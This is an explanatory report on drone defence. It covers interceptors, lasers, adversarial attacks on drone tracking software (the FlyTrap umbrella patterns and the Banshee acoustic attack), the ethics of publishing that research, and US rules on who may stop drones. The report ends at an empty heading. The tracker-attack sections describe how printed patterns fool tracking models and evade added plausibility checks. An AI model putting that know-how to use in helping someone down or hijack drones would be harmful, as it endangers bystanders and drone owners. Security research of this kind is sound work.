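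Garrett said he constantly rehearsed the launch in his head, because the interceptor might crash while flying over people. "I hope I never use it," he told Murray. Neither Murray's account nor the Transportation Department's summary mentions a capture during the tournament. Independent figures on how often such a net catches a fast or dodging drone are hard to find, so the evidence for the DroneHunter's reliability comes largely from its manufacturer.

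The defenders also need enough time to catch the drone before it reaches the crowd. Suppose they detect it 1,350 m from the stadium, approaching at 15 m/s, and their interceptor flies at 25 m/s. If they launch after 30 seconds, the two meet about 560 m from the stadium, ignoring take-off time. If they launch after 80 seconds, they meet about 90 m away, possibly above people queuing at the gates.

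### Drones that chase drones

Some interceptors stop a drone by ramming it. A pilot can steer the interceptor by video, but hitting a small drone this way is hard, so engineers have been trying to automate the chase.

In 2019, Wyder, Chen and colleagues described a 1.3 kg drone that followed another drone without satellite navigation or outside computers (*Autonomous drone hunter operating by deep learning and all-onboard computations*). They trained its software on nearly 59,000 images. It steered much as a consumer drone does when following a person, except that it was meant to close in rather than keep its distance.

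The hunter followed its target indoors at about 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Its software was 77 per cent accurate in cluttered surroundings and processed eight frames a second. It would soon have lost a drone flying at 15 metres per second, which would move nearly 2 metres between frames. The team tested only the chase and assumed that disabling a drone at close range would be easy.

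By 2026, software was helping Ukrainian interceptors destroy Russian Shahed-type attack drones. In *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, Varenikova (2026) describes watching a test of the P1-Sun Long, an interceptor made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, against a replica Shahed. The software spotted the replica long before a pilot could have and marked it with a green square on the pilot's screen. The pilot flew closer until he could make out the replica's shape, then ordered the interceptor to follow it and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was close enough, he pressed a button for the final attack.

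SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions. The company says it has made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds since November 2025, out of thousands of interceptions in all. That would make the AI-assisted share a few per cent at most. Without the number of attempts, we can't tell whether the software hits more often than a human pilot.

Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that another company, MaXon, had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. This is the share of the work done by software, not the success rate. An operator still selects the target and authorises the attack. SkyFall is testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects a raid, which would let one pilot oversee several at once.

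These results don't transfer easily to a stadium. A Shahed is several metres long and usually crosses open sky on a fairly steady course, while a camera drone is much smaller and can stop or turn sharply. Knocking a Shahed into a forest is also clearly better than letting it reach a city, but ramming a hobbyist's drone above 68,000 spectators could injure people the drone would never have harmed.

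### Lasers and gunfire

A laser heats one spot on a drone until something fails. It needs a clear view and has to stay on target. According to DroneXL, the US Army says each shot costs $3 and that a laser has cut cartel drone flights by 75 per cent. The cartels could have moved some of those flights elsewhere.

In February 2026, federal personnel in Texas twice fired a laser by mistake. Near El Paso, Customs and Border Protection used one borrowed from the Pentagon to shoot down what turned out to be metallic balloons, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). But Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the shot hit nothing. The agency had not coordinated with the FAA, which closed El Paso's airspace for a few hours, and airlines cancelled flights. About two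 weeks later, soldiers used a laser to shoot down one of the agency's drones, which it had launched without telling them.

The Pentagon and the FAA then tested a laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, and defence officials reported no damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to check that an automatic safety system would stop the laser from firing. At one point the laser shut down unexpectedly because the system had detected an unrelated aircraft approaching an Albuquerque airport miles away. In April the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser did not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft".

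The tests are reassuring about airliners, but they don't solve the problem behind the two Texas mistakes, in which crews misidentified their targets. Five US military bases are hosting lasers and high-power microwave weapons for a year. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who runs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, wants to learn the weapons' full cost and how to use them without closing a base's airspace each time.

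Gunfire is the oldest method and the least suitable for a city. Ukraine relied heavily on machine guns against Shaheds earlier in the war, and now has ground robots whose machine guns use AI to identify FPV drones. A gunner has to hit a small, fast target at short range, and bullets that miss can hit bystanders. Shooting may be the best option for a soldier in a trench. Shooting over a crowd would make sense only if the drone were clearly about to kill people and every other method had failed.

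### Making the equipment work together

At the World Cup, the FBI commanded drone defences in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and agencies of the Department of Homeland Security covered the other eight US host cities. Around Kansas City, each jurisdiction had its own system for detecting drones. A 76-day shutdown of the department had delayed federal grants, so cities were still installing equipment and training staff in the final weeks before the tournament.

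Many of the problems were mundane. On the day of a match at Levi's Stadium, one sensor wasn't communicating with the network because somebody had accidentally programmed it for another mission. The crew found the error in time. Petty Officer Trey Lee, a crew member, told Murray that much of the equipment had arrived at the last minute.

The tournament ended without a drone attack, but CSIS notes that the command system had been tested "only against hobbyists". The tournament provides no evidence of how well the defences would have worked against an attacker who sent several drones at once, or one that emitted no signal.

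In November 2026, five US departments agreed on a shared process for evaluating counter-drone technology before deployment (Singsit, 2026: *US agencies form ‘whole-of-government’ pact to counter drone threats*). The reviews are meant to limit effects on civilian aircraft and navigation (EconoTimes, 2026: *U.S. Agencies Coordinate Counter-Drone Testing and Deployment*). Following such a process might have prevented the El Paso closure. It would help less in a case like Reagan National, where the Secret Service already had radio limits and allegedly ignored them.

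### Could an interceptor hunt people?

The tracking technology in an interceptor can be adapted to people, and SkyFall is already testing something similar. In the same forest where Varenikova watched the interceptor, the company tested AI targeting for FPV drones that attack ground targets. Members of the team walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. The software found a colleague known as Forest, locked on to him and waited for the pilot to order a strike or stand down.

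An interceptor would need new training images before it could chase people, because a person among trees is harder to pick out than an aircraft against the sky, but it could steer on the same principle. Wyder and colleagues started with a network that recognised 80 kinds of object, including people, and changed it to detect only drones. Someone else could adapt such a network to detect people instead. The unarmed police drones that Dallas used at the World Cup already have a function called "Shadow", which makes the drone follow a suspect the pilot clicks on.

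Manufacturers can make an accidental attack on a person less likely by using software that recognises only aircraft. A minimum attack height would protect people on the ground even if recognition failed, but low-flying drones would escape. An automatic block like the one on the American laser could stop an attack when the system detects something it should not hit. Interceptors can also carry nets instead of explosives.

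Ukrainian companies and commanders emphasise human confirmation more than any other limit. Varenikova describes it as an ethical limitation rather than a technological one, so an army could remove it. It works only if the person has time to look. A pilot who has to approve ten attacks in a minute will probably approve nearly all of them.

These measures protect people much better against accidents than against an owner who wants to attack them, because the owner can change the software. Deliberate misuse is a matter for the law. The ban on attacking civilians applies whether a person or software steers the weapon, but the talks in Geneva have only opened a path towards an agreement on autonomous weapons. In the United States, officials expect the first equipment approved for local police to detect drones by radio and take over their control links rather than ram them. The list of approved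 equipment is not public, so if the government adds interceptors later, outsiders won't be able to check which limits they have.

### Protecting people on the ground

Street netting protects people even when nobody detects the drone. Ukrainians hang it over roads that drones attack, and it works the same way against radio-controlled, fibre-optic and autonomous drones. The net may catch the drone, or set off its explosive far enough above a car to do less damage. Crews have to cover the whole route and keep repairing the nets, often within range of the drones. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of casualties on covered and uncovered roads, so it is hard to say how many lives the nets save.

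A solid building, especially a room away from the windows, offers much better shelter than a parked car or a tree like the one that failed to hide a man in Kherson. But a drone can still set the building on fire.

Warnings help only if they are early enough to act on and more local than a nationwide air-raid alert. Portable radio detectors can give such warnings, but they miss fibre-optic drones, so somebody may set out on a dangerous road because their detector is silent.

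At a stadium, a warning can make the crowd run, which is what the alleged plotters against the White House fights wanted. Organisers therefore need to decide beforehand when people should leave and when they should move under a solid roof inside the venue.

Greenwood, a researcher who maps drone attacks on civilians, argues that aid organisations must give people advice on surviving drones. Many organisations avoid doing so because they think they know too little about new drones and that bad advice could kill somebody. Greenwood acknowledges the danger but thinks organisations use it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". People living under drones have told Greenwood that they need far more expert guidance than they get.

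The strongest objection is Greenwood's own point that sound advice can quickly become dangerous. Greenwood responds that specialists should monitor drone threats constantly, because a yearly review is too slow and the work is too technical for an intern or a non-specialist with other duties.

Greenwood's case is convincing, mainly because if aid organisations stay silent, people will still get advice from neighbours and social media, where nobody has to correct it when the drones change. Expert advice could include its date and the area it covers, so that people can tell when it may no longer be safe to follow.

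## Can the tracking software be deceived, and whom does that help?

An umbrella printed with the right pattern can make some shop-bought drones fly towards the person they are following, close enough for that person to net or hit them. In tests on one popular model, the umbrella failed four times out of ten. It has no effect on a drone that a pilot is steering by hand.

The umbrella comes from FlyTrap, a study that Xie and colleagues presented in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference.

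### How the umbrella pulls a drone in

The printed pattern makes the tracker draw a smaller box around part of the umbrella. A drone following someone judges distance by the size of that box, so it reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer.

With the camera from the earlier examples, a person 10 m away fills a box 170 pixels tall. If the umbrella's pattern shrinks the box to 85 pixels, the drone flies forward until the box is 170 pixels tall again. If the box stays on the same part of the umbrella, its height doubles when the distance halves, so the drone would stop at 5 m. It comes closer than 5 m only if the box keeps shrinking relative to the umbrella as the drone approaches, and Xie and colleagues designed some patterns to cause this.

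The drone keeps tracking its target, and the pilot's screen still shows a lock. In one test, the researchers' recording of a DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller screen showed the green tracking box settling on a small patch of the umbrella. The drone flew forward at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5.

### What the scores measure

The team first tested the patterns on video. They filmed four people from the air, digitally added the patterns to the umbrellas, and ran four publicly available trackers on the footage. For comparison, they tried umbrellas printed with a photo of the person being followed, which anyone could make.

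A video frame counted as a success if the tracker drew a small enough box entirely within the umbrella and gave it a high enough confidence score. The thresholds for size and confidence are a matter of choice, so the researchers averaged the results over a range of them, from lenient to strict.

| Test footage | FlyTrap pattern | Printed photo |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar person and place | 53.6% | 36.0% |
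| New place | 61.8% | 27.3% |
| New person | 56.6% | 15.0% |
| New person and new place | 34.0% | 12.6% |

The last row matters most to anyone who might be followed unexpectedly, because nobody can prepare a pattern for every street. The pattern did worse on unfamiliar footage than on familiar footage, but it still beat the photo on all four trackers.

Small differences in the table mean little. The pattern scored higher in a new place than in a familiar one, although unfamiliar surroundings are unlikely to have helped it. Each row is based on only six or seven videos of the person with the umbrella, so the choice of videos probably explains the difference. The scores are also averages, and results varied widely between trackers. On familiar footage the pattern scored 78.7 per cent against one tracker and 35.6 per cent against another, where the photo did slightly better.

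None of these figures is the chance of catching a drone. A pattern that always cut the box to half the umbrella's area, and no further, would score about 50 per cent. Halving the box's height would halve the drone's distance. Xie and colleagues say that halving its area would do the same, but if the umbrella looked as large as the person, that would only bring a drone from 12 m to about 8.5 m (12 × √0.5).

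### A drone carried by hand

Xie and colleagues also built their own following drone so that they knew exactly which tracker it was running. For safety, and to measure distances accurately, they carried it towards the umbrella by hand instead of flying it. They stopped when the tracker's box returned to its original size, which is where a flying drone should stop. They did this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m.

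The researchers counted a capture when the drone ended up within 9 m, their figure for the reach of a net gun, and every pattern had a 100 per cent capture rate. But a drone that starts at 6 m is within reach before anyone opens an umbrella. If the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven trials met the standard from the outset, and the longest needed the drone to come only 3 m closer. The capture rate is therefore weak evidence that the patterns draw drones in.

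The crash results are much stronger, because a crash meant coming within 0.5 m and no trial started anywhere near that close. The two patterns designed to keep shrinking the box succeeded from all seven distances, while the four simpler patterns never did. But a person carried the drone in these trials, so the results don't account for wind, momentum or any safety software that might interrupt the flight. In their conference slides, Xie and colleagues report that the design can pull a tracking drone within 0.5 m with 100 per cent success, without mentioning that a person was carrying it.

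### Tests on shop-bought drones

The most useful evidence comes from real flights with three consumer models, whose tracking software the researchers could not inspect. *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026) reports that Xie told Military.com the team chose these models because they were among the most advanced consumer drones and had large market shares. The team flew each drone ten times.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
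|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already there | Already there | 8 of 10 |

The researchers included the 6 m mark because a projector at that range could disrupt the cameras that some drones use to avoid obstacles.

These results show that the flaw exists in products people can buy, but they give only a rough idea of how often the umbrella would work. With only ten flights, six successes could come from a true rate anywhere between about 26 and 88 per cent. A success also meant only that the drone came within 9 m, and the person with the net gun would still have to hit it. The team did shoot a net at a Mini 4 Pro to show that a capture was possible.

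A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the drones in ten repeated tests, so the patterned umbrella's effect came from its pattern, not from hiding the person. Magill (2026) explains in *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* that the umbrella needs a special design, but a reader who saw only the title might try an ordinary one.

The two smaller drones were easier to crash. Xie and colleagues suspect that they lack a check that the Mini 4 Pro makes on its tracking before it acts. DroneXL (2026) notes that the original HoverAir X1 also has no obstacle sensors, so it has no other sensor to check its camera against.

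### Where the umbrella stops working

A pattern designed for one tracker usually fails on others. The simpler patterns scored an average of 13.1 per cent on trackers they were not designed for, and those that keep shrinking the box averaged 4.0 per cent. The patterns that brought the hand-carried drone within half a metre are therefore the least likely to work on an unfamiliar product. Only one of the team's umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, and it had one of the simpler patterns, which happens to look a little like a standing person.

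Distance is less of a problem against ordinary consumer drones, which usually follow people from 20 m or less. When the researchers filmed the umbrellas with a phone, the patterns worked at 20 m, and some possibly worked at 30 or 40 m, but nearly all their other tests took place within 20 m. Some police drones work from much further away. Xie and colleagues cite one from the American manufacturer Skydio that can read a number plate from about 250 m and track a vehicle from up to 4.8 km. Someone watched from that far away might not know the drone was there, and so might not know to point an umbrella at it.

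Most of the test videos also showed one person alone. In a single extra video, the effect continued while somebody else walked past.

Nobody has published a test of the umbrella on a military or police drone. In February 2026 DroneXL predicted that researchers would demonstrate something similar on such a drone within six months. Even if they do, the umbrella is the wrong defence against an armed drone, because it exploits software that keeps a drone at a distance from the person it follows, and an attack drone flies at its target. Xie and colleagues list attacks with explosives among the crimes that a distance-pulling attack might help people resist, but pulling an explosive closer would make things worse, so people in Kherson, for example, should not rely on it.

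### Earlier attacks made trackers lose people

Seven years before FlyTrap, Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, made posters that looked like colourful art. When a person walked in front of one, the tracker locked on to the poster as the person walked away. Wiyatno and Xu designed the posters in a simulator, then showed that they also worked on real cameras and robots. They believed theirs was the first attack of this kind on software that follows a target from frame to frame, and they mentioned drone photography and surveillance as areas it could affect.

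*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, a 2023 survey, describes a later attack that made trackers significantly worse in real-world tests, and notes that researchers had tried several other attacks only on digital images. In *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (2022), Muller, Man and colleagues projected patterns of light that moved a tracker's box to a place they chose. This usually took between 0.3 and 3 seconds and succeeded in 81 to 89 per cent of real-world tests. They had self-driving cars and security cameras in mind, where a misplaced box could cause a collision or hide an intruder.

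Xie and colleagues argue that making a drone lose track of someone is a poor defence because the operator can mark the person again. Catching the drone ends the pursuit. They also doubt that posters, television screens or projectors are practical outdoors, where the person being followed has to carry the equipment and can't control the light.

Before FlyTrap, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, used a second drone carrying printed images to lead away a drone that was supposed to follow a person. They knew the inner workings of the program they attacked, which was publicly available and written for very small research drones. FlyTrap's main advance was to achieve something similar against drones sold in shops, using an object that the person being followed can carry.

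### Sound can switch the target

A newer attack uses sound to make a drone follow the wrong person. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) disturbed the motion sensor that keeps a drone's camera steady. The camera drifted, and the tracker often switched to someone standing nearby.

The acoustic attack made the tracker switch targets or lose its target in 95.5 per cent of real-world trials, most of which took place on a workbench. In ten trials with a commercial drone in flight, the tracker switched to the wrong person six times and lost everyone twice. The researchers had attached the sound source to the drone beforehand, which someone being followed by a stranger's drone could not do. They tested sound from a separate speaker only on the bench.

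An attack that switches the target moves the pursuit to a bystander, who may not know that a police drone is now following him as a suspect. The umbrella doesn't create this problem, because only the person being followed can use it and it draws the drone to her. Switching the target could also let a thief lead a hobbyist's drone away from its owner.

### Can manufacturers fix it?

Some defences check whether a tracker's output is plausible. One, originally designed for self-driving cars, tests whether the box the tracker draws around its target changes shape and moves as a person's would. It raised an alarm for 60.7 per cent of ordinary FlyTrap attacks, but only 2.8 per cent after the researchers redesigned the patterns to evade it.

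Another defence compares the tracker's box with the output of separate software that detects people and their poses. Redesigned patterns cut its alarm rate from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent, which is still fairly high. But it also raised an alarm for an ordinary umbrella 66.3 per cent of the time, so false alarms would often interrupt a drone's tracking in the rain. A third defence, which checks for suspicious changes in the drone's own movement, missed the attack at every setting the team tried in a simulator.

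These results suggest that one extra check may not solve the problem, but they apply to attackers who know exactly which tracker and check they face. The researchers didn't try the redesigned patterns on the commercial drones. A check might still stop the one umbrella that worked on those drones, even if a well-prepared attacker could evade it.

Xie and colleagues also considered training trackers to resist such patterns, but they know of no method for doing this with software that follows a single target. They judged an existing defence for such trackers too slow for a drone in flight. Better trackers may not help by themselves, because Li and colleagues found that those designed to cope with a shaky camera or a similar-looking person were often more likely to switch to the wrong target. But doubling the number of frames the tracker processed each second made their attack less effective.

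DroneXL suggests making the drone check what its camera shows against other sensors before acting on it, but accepts that this is difficult on light, cheap aircraft. A partial version looks feasible on drones that already have a range sensor. The DJI Neo 2's forward laser reaches 8 m, so the drone could be kept at least a few metres from anything, whatever the size of the tracking box. That should prevent many crashes, but it wouldn't stop somebody with a net gun that reaches 9 m.

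The researchers told DJI and HoverAir about the flaw before they released the work. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described, "as our products are not intended for military purposes". That doesn't answer the main concern, since stalking and police surveillance are civilian uses. The press has reported no public response from HoverAir, and neither company is known to have released a fix. DroneXL doubts that a software update could fix the flaw, because the tracking is built on the assumption that a smaller box means a more distant person.

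### Would it help a stalking victim?

Alfred Chen, who led the research with Xie, told Magill that the discovery was "a double-edged sword" because it could hinder the police as well as protect people. He hoped it could lead to products that guard against drone stalkers, and said the subject had become more personal since he had a daughter.

A stalking victim would need to have the umbrella with her when the drone appeared, and its pattern would have to work on a model she probably couldn't identify. The drone would also have to be following her automatically, which is not known to have happened in any of the stalking cases described earlier. If the umbrella worked, the drone would fly at her, sometimes fast, and she would have to catch it or knock it down without getting hurt. Catching it or knocking it down might also be illegal. For most victims, keeping a record of the flights is safer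 and more likely to help.

People trying to avoid the police have some advantages over victims. An organised smuggling group has time and money to prepare, and it can expect the same agency's drones to come back. But an officer usually watches a police drone's video and can take over if the drone starts descending towards a suspect for no reason. The officer would also see where the person with the umbrella went. Bringing down the drone might give a smuggler a few minutes, but it would also be another crime for the police to investigate.

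The team's user study is weaker evidence of how easily someone could use the umbrella unnoticed. The researchers showed 200 Americans a video of a crowd with one person holding an umbrella on a dry day. More than half didn't notice the person, and 79 per cent said that using an umbrella in dry weather wasn't abnormal. Only ten picked the FlyTrap umbrella as the most suspicious of nine. But the participants didn't see anyone point an umbrella at an approaching drone, which would be hard for a police pilot to miss.

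At present, the umbrella offers little to either group. The research most helps people who buy, regulate or supervise following drones, because they now know that the software can fail in a way that brings the aircraft down on somebody. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2026), Xie said that if control of an autonomous drone is so easy to seize, people should reconsider using such drones in public and in law enforcement. The evidence doesn't show that it is easy, since only one umbrella worked on the commercial models, after about a year of experiments. It does support a more modest rule that police forces shouldn't let a drone follow anyone without an officer ready to take over.

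### Should researchers publish this?

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately, give the manufacturer time to fix it, and then publish. Xie and colleagues reported the flaw privately, and DroneXL notes that their paper appeared online in September 2025, five months before the conference. The usual practice assumes that a fix will exist, but drones already in use may stay vulnerable for as long as they fly.

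The case for publishing anyway is good. The flaw existed whether or not anyone described it, and others could build on earlier attacks on trackers. Police forces were already buying drones with this function and could hardly plan for a weakness they did not know about. Publication also lets other researchers check the results, including those of the hand-carried trials, whose limits are clear only because the paper describes the trials in full.

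The team's full release is harder to justify. Besides the paper and videos, it includes the software, the data and finished patterns. Anyone who can get a finished pattern printed can use it without knowing anything about machine learning. Xie and colleagues could have published the paper and shared the patterns only with researchers who asked for them. But this would also have kept the patterns from the stalking victims whom Chen wants to help, while a well-funded criminal group could probably have made its own.

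At the manufacturer's request, Li and colleagues did not name the drone they attacked, but they published their code and said that the flaw might affect many other products. Withholding the name protects the company's reputation more than it protects the public, because owners can't find out whether their drone is affected, while anyone with the code and the right skills can test any model. Xie and colleagues named all three drones, which was more useful to the people who own them.

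The possible harm should count for a lot in decisions about publishing such research. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany showed how to decode the unencrypted signals that DJI drones broadcast, which reveal where the pilot is. DroneXL points out that this put pilots in war zones at serious risk. Publishing FlyTrap will probably do much less harm, mostly some lost drones and perhaps a few injuries, so the researchers were right to publish it. But the finished patterns added little to the warning, and the team could have withheld them until the manufacturers had responded.

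## Who may lawfully stop a drone?

In the United States, only federal agents and specially trained state and local officers may bring down a drone in flight. Anyone else who tries it, including most police officers, risks breaking federal law.

### Why it takes a special law

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, its radio link as a communication and its electronics as a computer. Each has its own federal protection, mostly written for other purposes. The table is based on the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

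| What the defender does | Federal law it may break |
|---|---|
| Reads the signals between drone and pilot | Wiretapping laws |
| Takes over the drone's controls | The main anti-hacking law |
| Jams the radio link or satellite navigation | Laws protecting communications systems and satellites |
| Nets, rams or shoots the drone | Laws against seizing or destroying aircraft |

Radar, cameras and microphones don't raise these problems, because they never touch the drone's communications.

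Congress has left all of these laws in place but conditionally exempted certain officers from them. The exemption doesn't cover radio licensing, so police still need permission from the Federal Communications Commission to use a jammer or any other transmitter, according to an order by the FCC (2026).

### A federal monopoly

Until December 2025, only a few federal bodies could lawfully stop drones, chiefly the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which received the power in 2018. Since then, venues have asked them for counter-drone help 121,000 times and received it 77 times, or about once per 1,570 requests, according to CSIS. This shows how few federal teams there were, but a request doesn't mean an event was in danger, since venues can ask for help with a routine match.

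Officials had proposed sharing the power years earlier. The *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let local police, and the owners of airports and critical infrastructure, use detection equipment that wiretapping and hacking laws might otherwise forbid. Arguments about privacy and oversight delayed legislation, according to the University of Virginia's *Countering Drone Threats*.

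Congress passed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025, as part of the annual defence law. The act let trained state and local police and prison officers stop drones as well as detect them. For private owners, it went no further than the 2022 plan and added no new powers. It also widened federal powers, so that federal agents may now stop a drone whenever necessary to enforce the law or protect the public, while local officers may act only against a credible threat.

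The U.S. Senate's *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), a separate bipartisan bill introduced three days before the law passed, would have given officials 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to write the detailed rules. The interim rule took effect on 1 July, nearly three weeks into the World Cup, and the public could comment on it only afterwards, until 4 September (ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026)). Before the rule took effect, 60 state and local officers had worked at the tournament as temporary federal officers.

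### Which officers qualify

The interim rule, published as the Department of Homeland Security's *6 CFR Part 124*, covers police and prison agencies run by states, local governments, tribes and US territories. The person who stops the drone must be an agency employee, hold an FBI certificate for that type of equipment, and have the FAA licence that commercial drone pilots need. Contractors may maintain the equipment but may not operate it against a drone, so a city can't hire a company to stop drones at its stadium.

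A commander may order the operator to hold back, but may not order the operator to act if they think the legal conditions are not met. The agency may not punish an operator who refuses in good faith. This is a good safeguard, because a police chief under pressure may know less about the drone than the person watching the sensors.

Officers who only detect drones can take a free online course. Officers who stop drones need a two-week residential course at the FBI's centre in Huntsville, Alabama, although prison officers can take a shorter one. By 1 July 2026 the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. Each class had at most 16 students, according to the Police Executive Research Forum. Running one class at a time all year, the centre could train at most 416 officers, while venues have been asking for help roughly 15,000 times a year.

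Under the rule, a trained agency may protect events for its neighbours, so not every police force needs its own operators. But a shared team needs enough officers to cover several matches on the same day.

Money for equipment has arrived faster than training, so some cities could end up with expensive systems and nobody qualified to use them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency awarded its World Cup grants 25 days after applications closed, and a second round will reach every state and territory. The Act also lets police spend two existing federal grants on approved counter-drone systems. The World Cup grants run until September 2028 and do not cover upkeep after that. CSIS says it is unclear whether states such as Missouri, which bought $14.2 million of equipment, will maintain it.

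### What counts as a credible threat?

The Act covers threats to people, facilities, large public gatherings, critical infrastructure and prisons. Since people can be anywhere, this list excludes very few places. The main limit is that the threat must be credible, meaning that a reasonable officer with the same training and information would conclude that the drone poses a specific risk.

Officers may consider intelligence, an unusual attachment, an approach towards a crowd, a pilot's failure to respond to warnings, or flight in restricted airspace. A history of illegal flights at the same place is not enough without some sign that this particular drone is a danger now.

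A harmless flight can easily meet this test. The drone that a man flew towards Levi's Stadium to film the World Cup match was in restricted airspace and approaching a crowd. An officer could reasonably have judged it a threat, because the test depends on how the flight looks, whatever the pilot intends.

Under the rule, officers must use the least disruptive method that will work, warn the pilot first if there is time, and consider whether stopping the drone would endanger people more than leaving it alone.

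### Equipment and paperwork

Six federal bodies jointly keep a list of permitted types of technology and a second list of approved models. Once the second list includes models of a given type, police may use only the listed models of that type. Until then, they may use any product of a permitted type if the operator has a certificate covering that type and training from the manufacturer. This is a weak point because a police force could buy transmitting equipment before anyone has finished the radio interference tests required for the second list, although the FCC would still have to authorise its use.

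| When | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| 30 days before an operation, if feasible | Tell the federal agencies the place, dates and equipment |
| 7 days before, if feasible | Submit a plan that a senior official has signed and a lawyer has reviewed |
| Within 5 minutes of using a system to stop a drone, or as soon as practicable | Notify the FAA |
| Within 48 hours of stopping a drone or finishing the operation | Report what happened |
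| Every six months | Summarise all operations |

Police don't need the Justice or Homeland Security departments to approve the operation, but they must finish coordinating with the FAA and the FCC before it starts. One plan can cover up to 30 days, or up to a year at a prison or a venue with regular events.

If somebody's life is in immediate danger, officers may act first and complete the notifications within two hours, but only if their agency already has certified operators and permitted equipment. The exception would not protect an ordinary patrol officer who shot down an armed drone heading for a crowd, although a prosecutor would probably be reluctant to bring charges.

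Police who find the pilot need no such certificate. They can seize a drone on the ground under their ordinary powers, for example as evidence during an arrest, and this remains the simplest method for most forces.

### Privacy limits and their gaps

Police may intercept a drone's signals only as far as necessary to deal with a threat. Officers must choose the narrowest workable settings and delete irrelevant material. They may keep records of the control signals for up to 180 days, or longer for purposes such as a criminal case or lawsuit. They generally may not share these records for an investigation unrelated to the drone.

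The definition of control signals can include video from the drone's camera if the pilot needs it to steer, so officers may lawfully end up watching what the pilot sees.

The rule also forbids using these powers "solely" to interfere with people exercising rights such as free speech, and that word leaves room for disputes. If the authorities restrict the airspace above a protest and a news crew flies a camera drone there, an officer who dislikes the coverage could cite the airspace violation as a second reason for stopping the drone. The rule separately bars officers from treating protected activity as evidence of a threat, which helps, but a court would still have to work out the officer's real motive.

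The penalties are stronger for skipping federal coordination than for breaching privacy. Under the U.S. Congress' *6 USC 124n-1* (2025), an agency that knowingly stops a drone without the required coordination faces a fine of up to $100,000 per violation or suspension of its powers. Breaches of the privacy requirements carry no fines, and the government enforces those requirements mainly through audits and by suspending certificates. The rule gives individuals no new right to sue, although the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches still applies. It also directs agencies to withhold sensitive operational details from public records requests, so a person whose signals the police kept too long may never find out.

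### What has happened since July

On 2 July the FCC let manufacturers sell listed systems to police before the usual equipment approval, and gave police broad temporary permission to transmit, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider four of its counter-drone actions. It argues that FCC staff departed from the Commission's interpretation of jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Phone companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, but it also matters to their customers, who may need to call for help near a stadium where police are jamming a drone.

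At a federal test site in September, Homeland Security scientists had local officers try out equipment for stopping drones. Their programme publishes reports for emergency services, according to *DHS Tests Counter-Drone Tech With State and Local Law Enforcement* (2026). These reports should make small police forces less dependent on sellers' claims.

On 6 October, 29 governors from both parties asked for more places at the FBI's centre, regional courses, special training for prison staff and access for the National Guard (Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). A week later, Chingarande (2026), in *Secret Service Jammed Drone During Army-Navy Game in Baltimore*, reported that the Secret Service had jammed a drone at the football game, which President Trump attended. That was a federal operation, so it is little evidence of how local police will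 use their new powers.

Better evidence may come from a report to Congress. The Senate's bill required the first one within a year of the Act, which would be 18 December 2026. It is meant to list where local officers stopped drones, how they did it and any resulting aviation accidents.

### Britain, Germany, Australia and the European Union

Paterson and Khalil compared other countries' laws in March 2026, when Germany and Australia were still considering changes.

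The United Kingdom has been judged arguably the most active country in countering drones. Drones disrupted Gatwick Airport in 2018, and a 2021 law gave police wider powers against them. Britain also has flight restriction zones around sensitive sites.

Germany was preparing to let its armed forces stop drones over important infrastructure at home, and was drafting separate reforms for the police. Using soldiers to stop drones is a significant step because the German constitution tightly limits what the army may do inside the country.

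Australia had changed less. Because of its ban on jammers, police can use counter-drone tools only in exceptional circumstances. The government was considering wider police powers, and the military was buying counter-drone systems, some to protect sites in Australia.

The European Union leaves this kind of policing to its member states. Its proposed "Drone Wall" would connect national systems for detecting and stopping hostile drones, but the plan had stalled by March for lack of coordination and political support. It is aimed mainly at Russian drones, so Paterson and Khalil doubt it would work well against an attacker who launched a drone inside Europe.

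No other government in this comparison had a close equivalent to the American arrangement, in which thousands of local agencies can qualify for the same power to stop drones through one federal school. This puts trained officers closer to the places that need protection, but it also gives the federal government many more agencies to supervise.

### How much power is enough?

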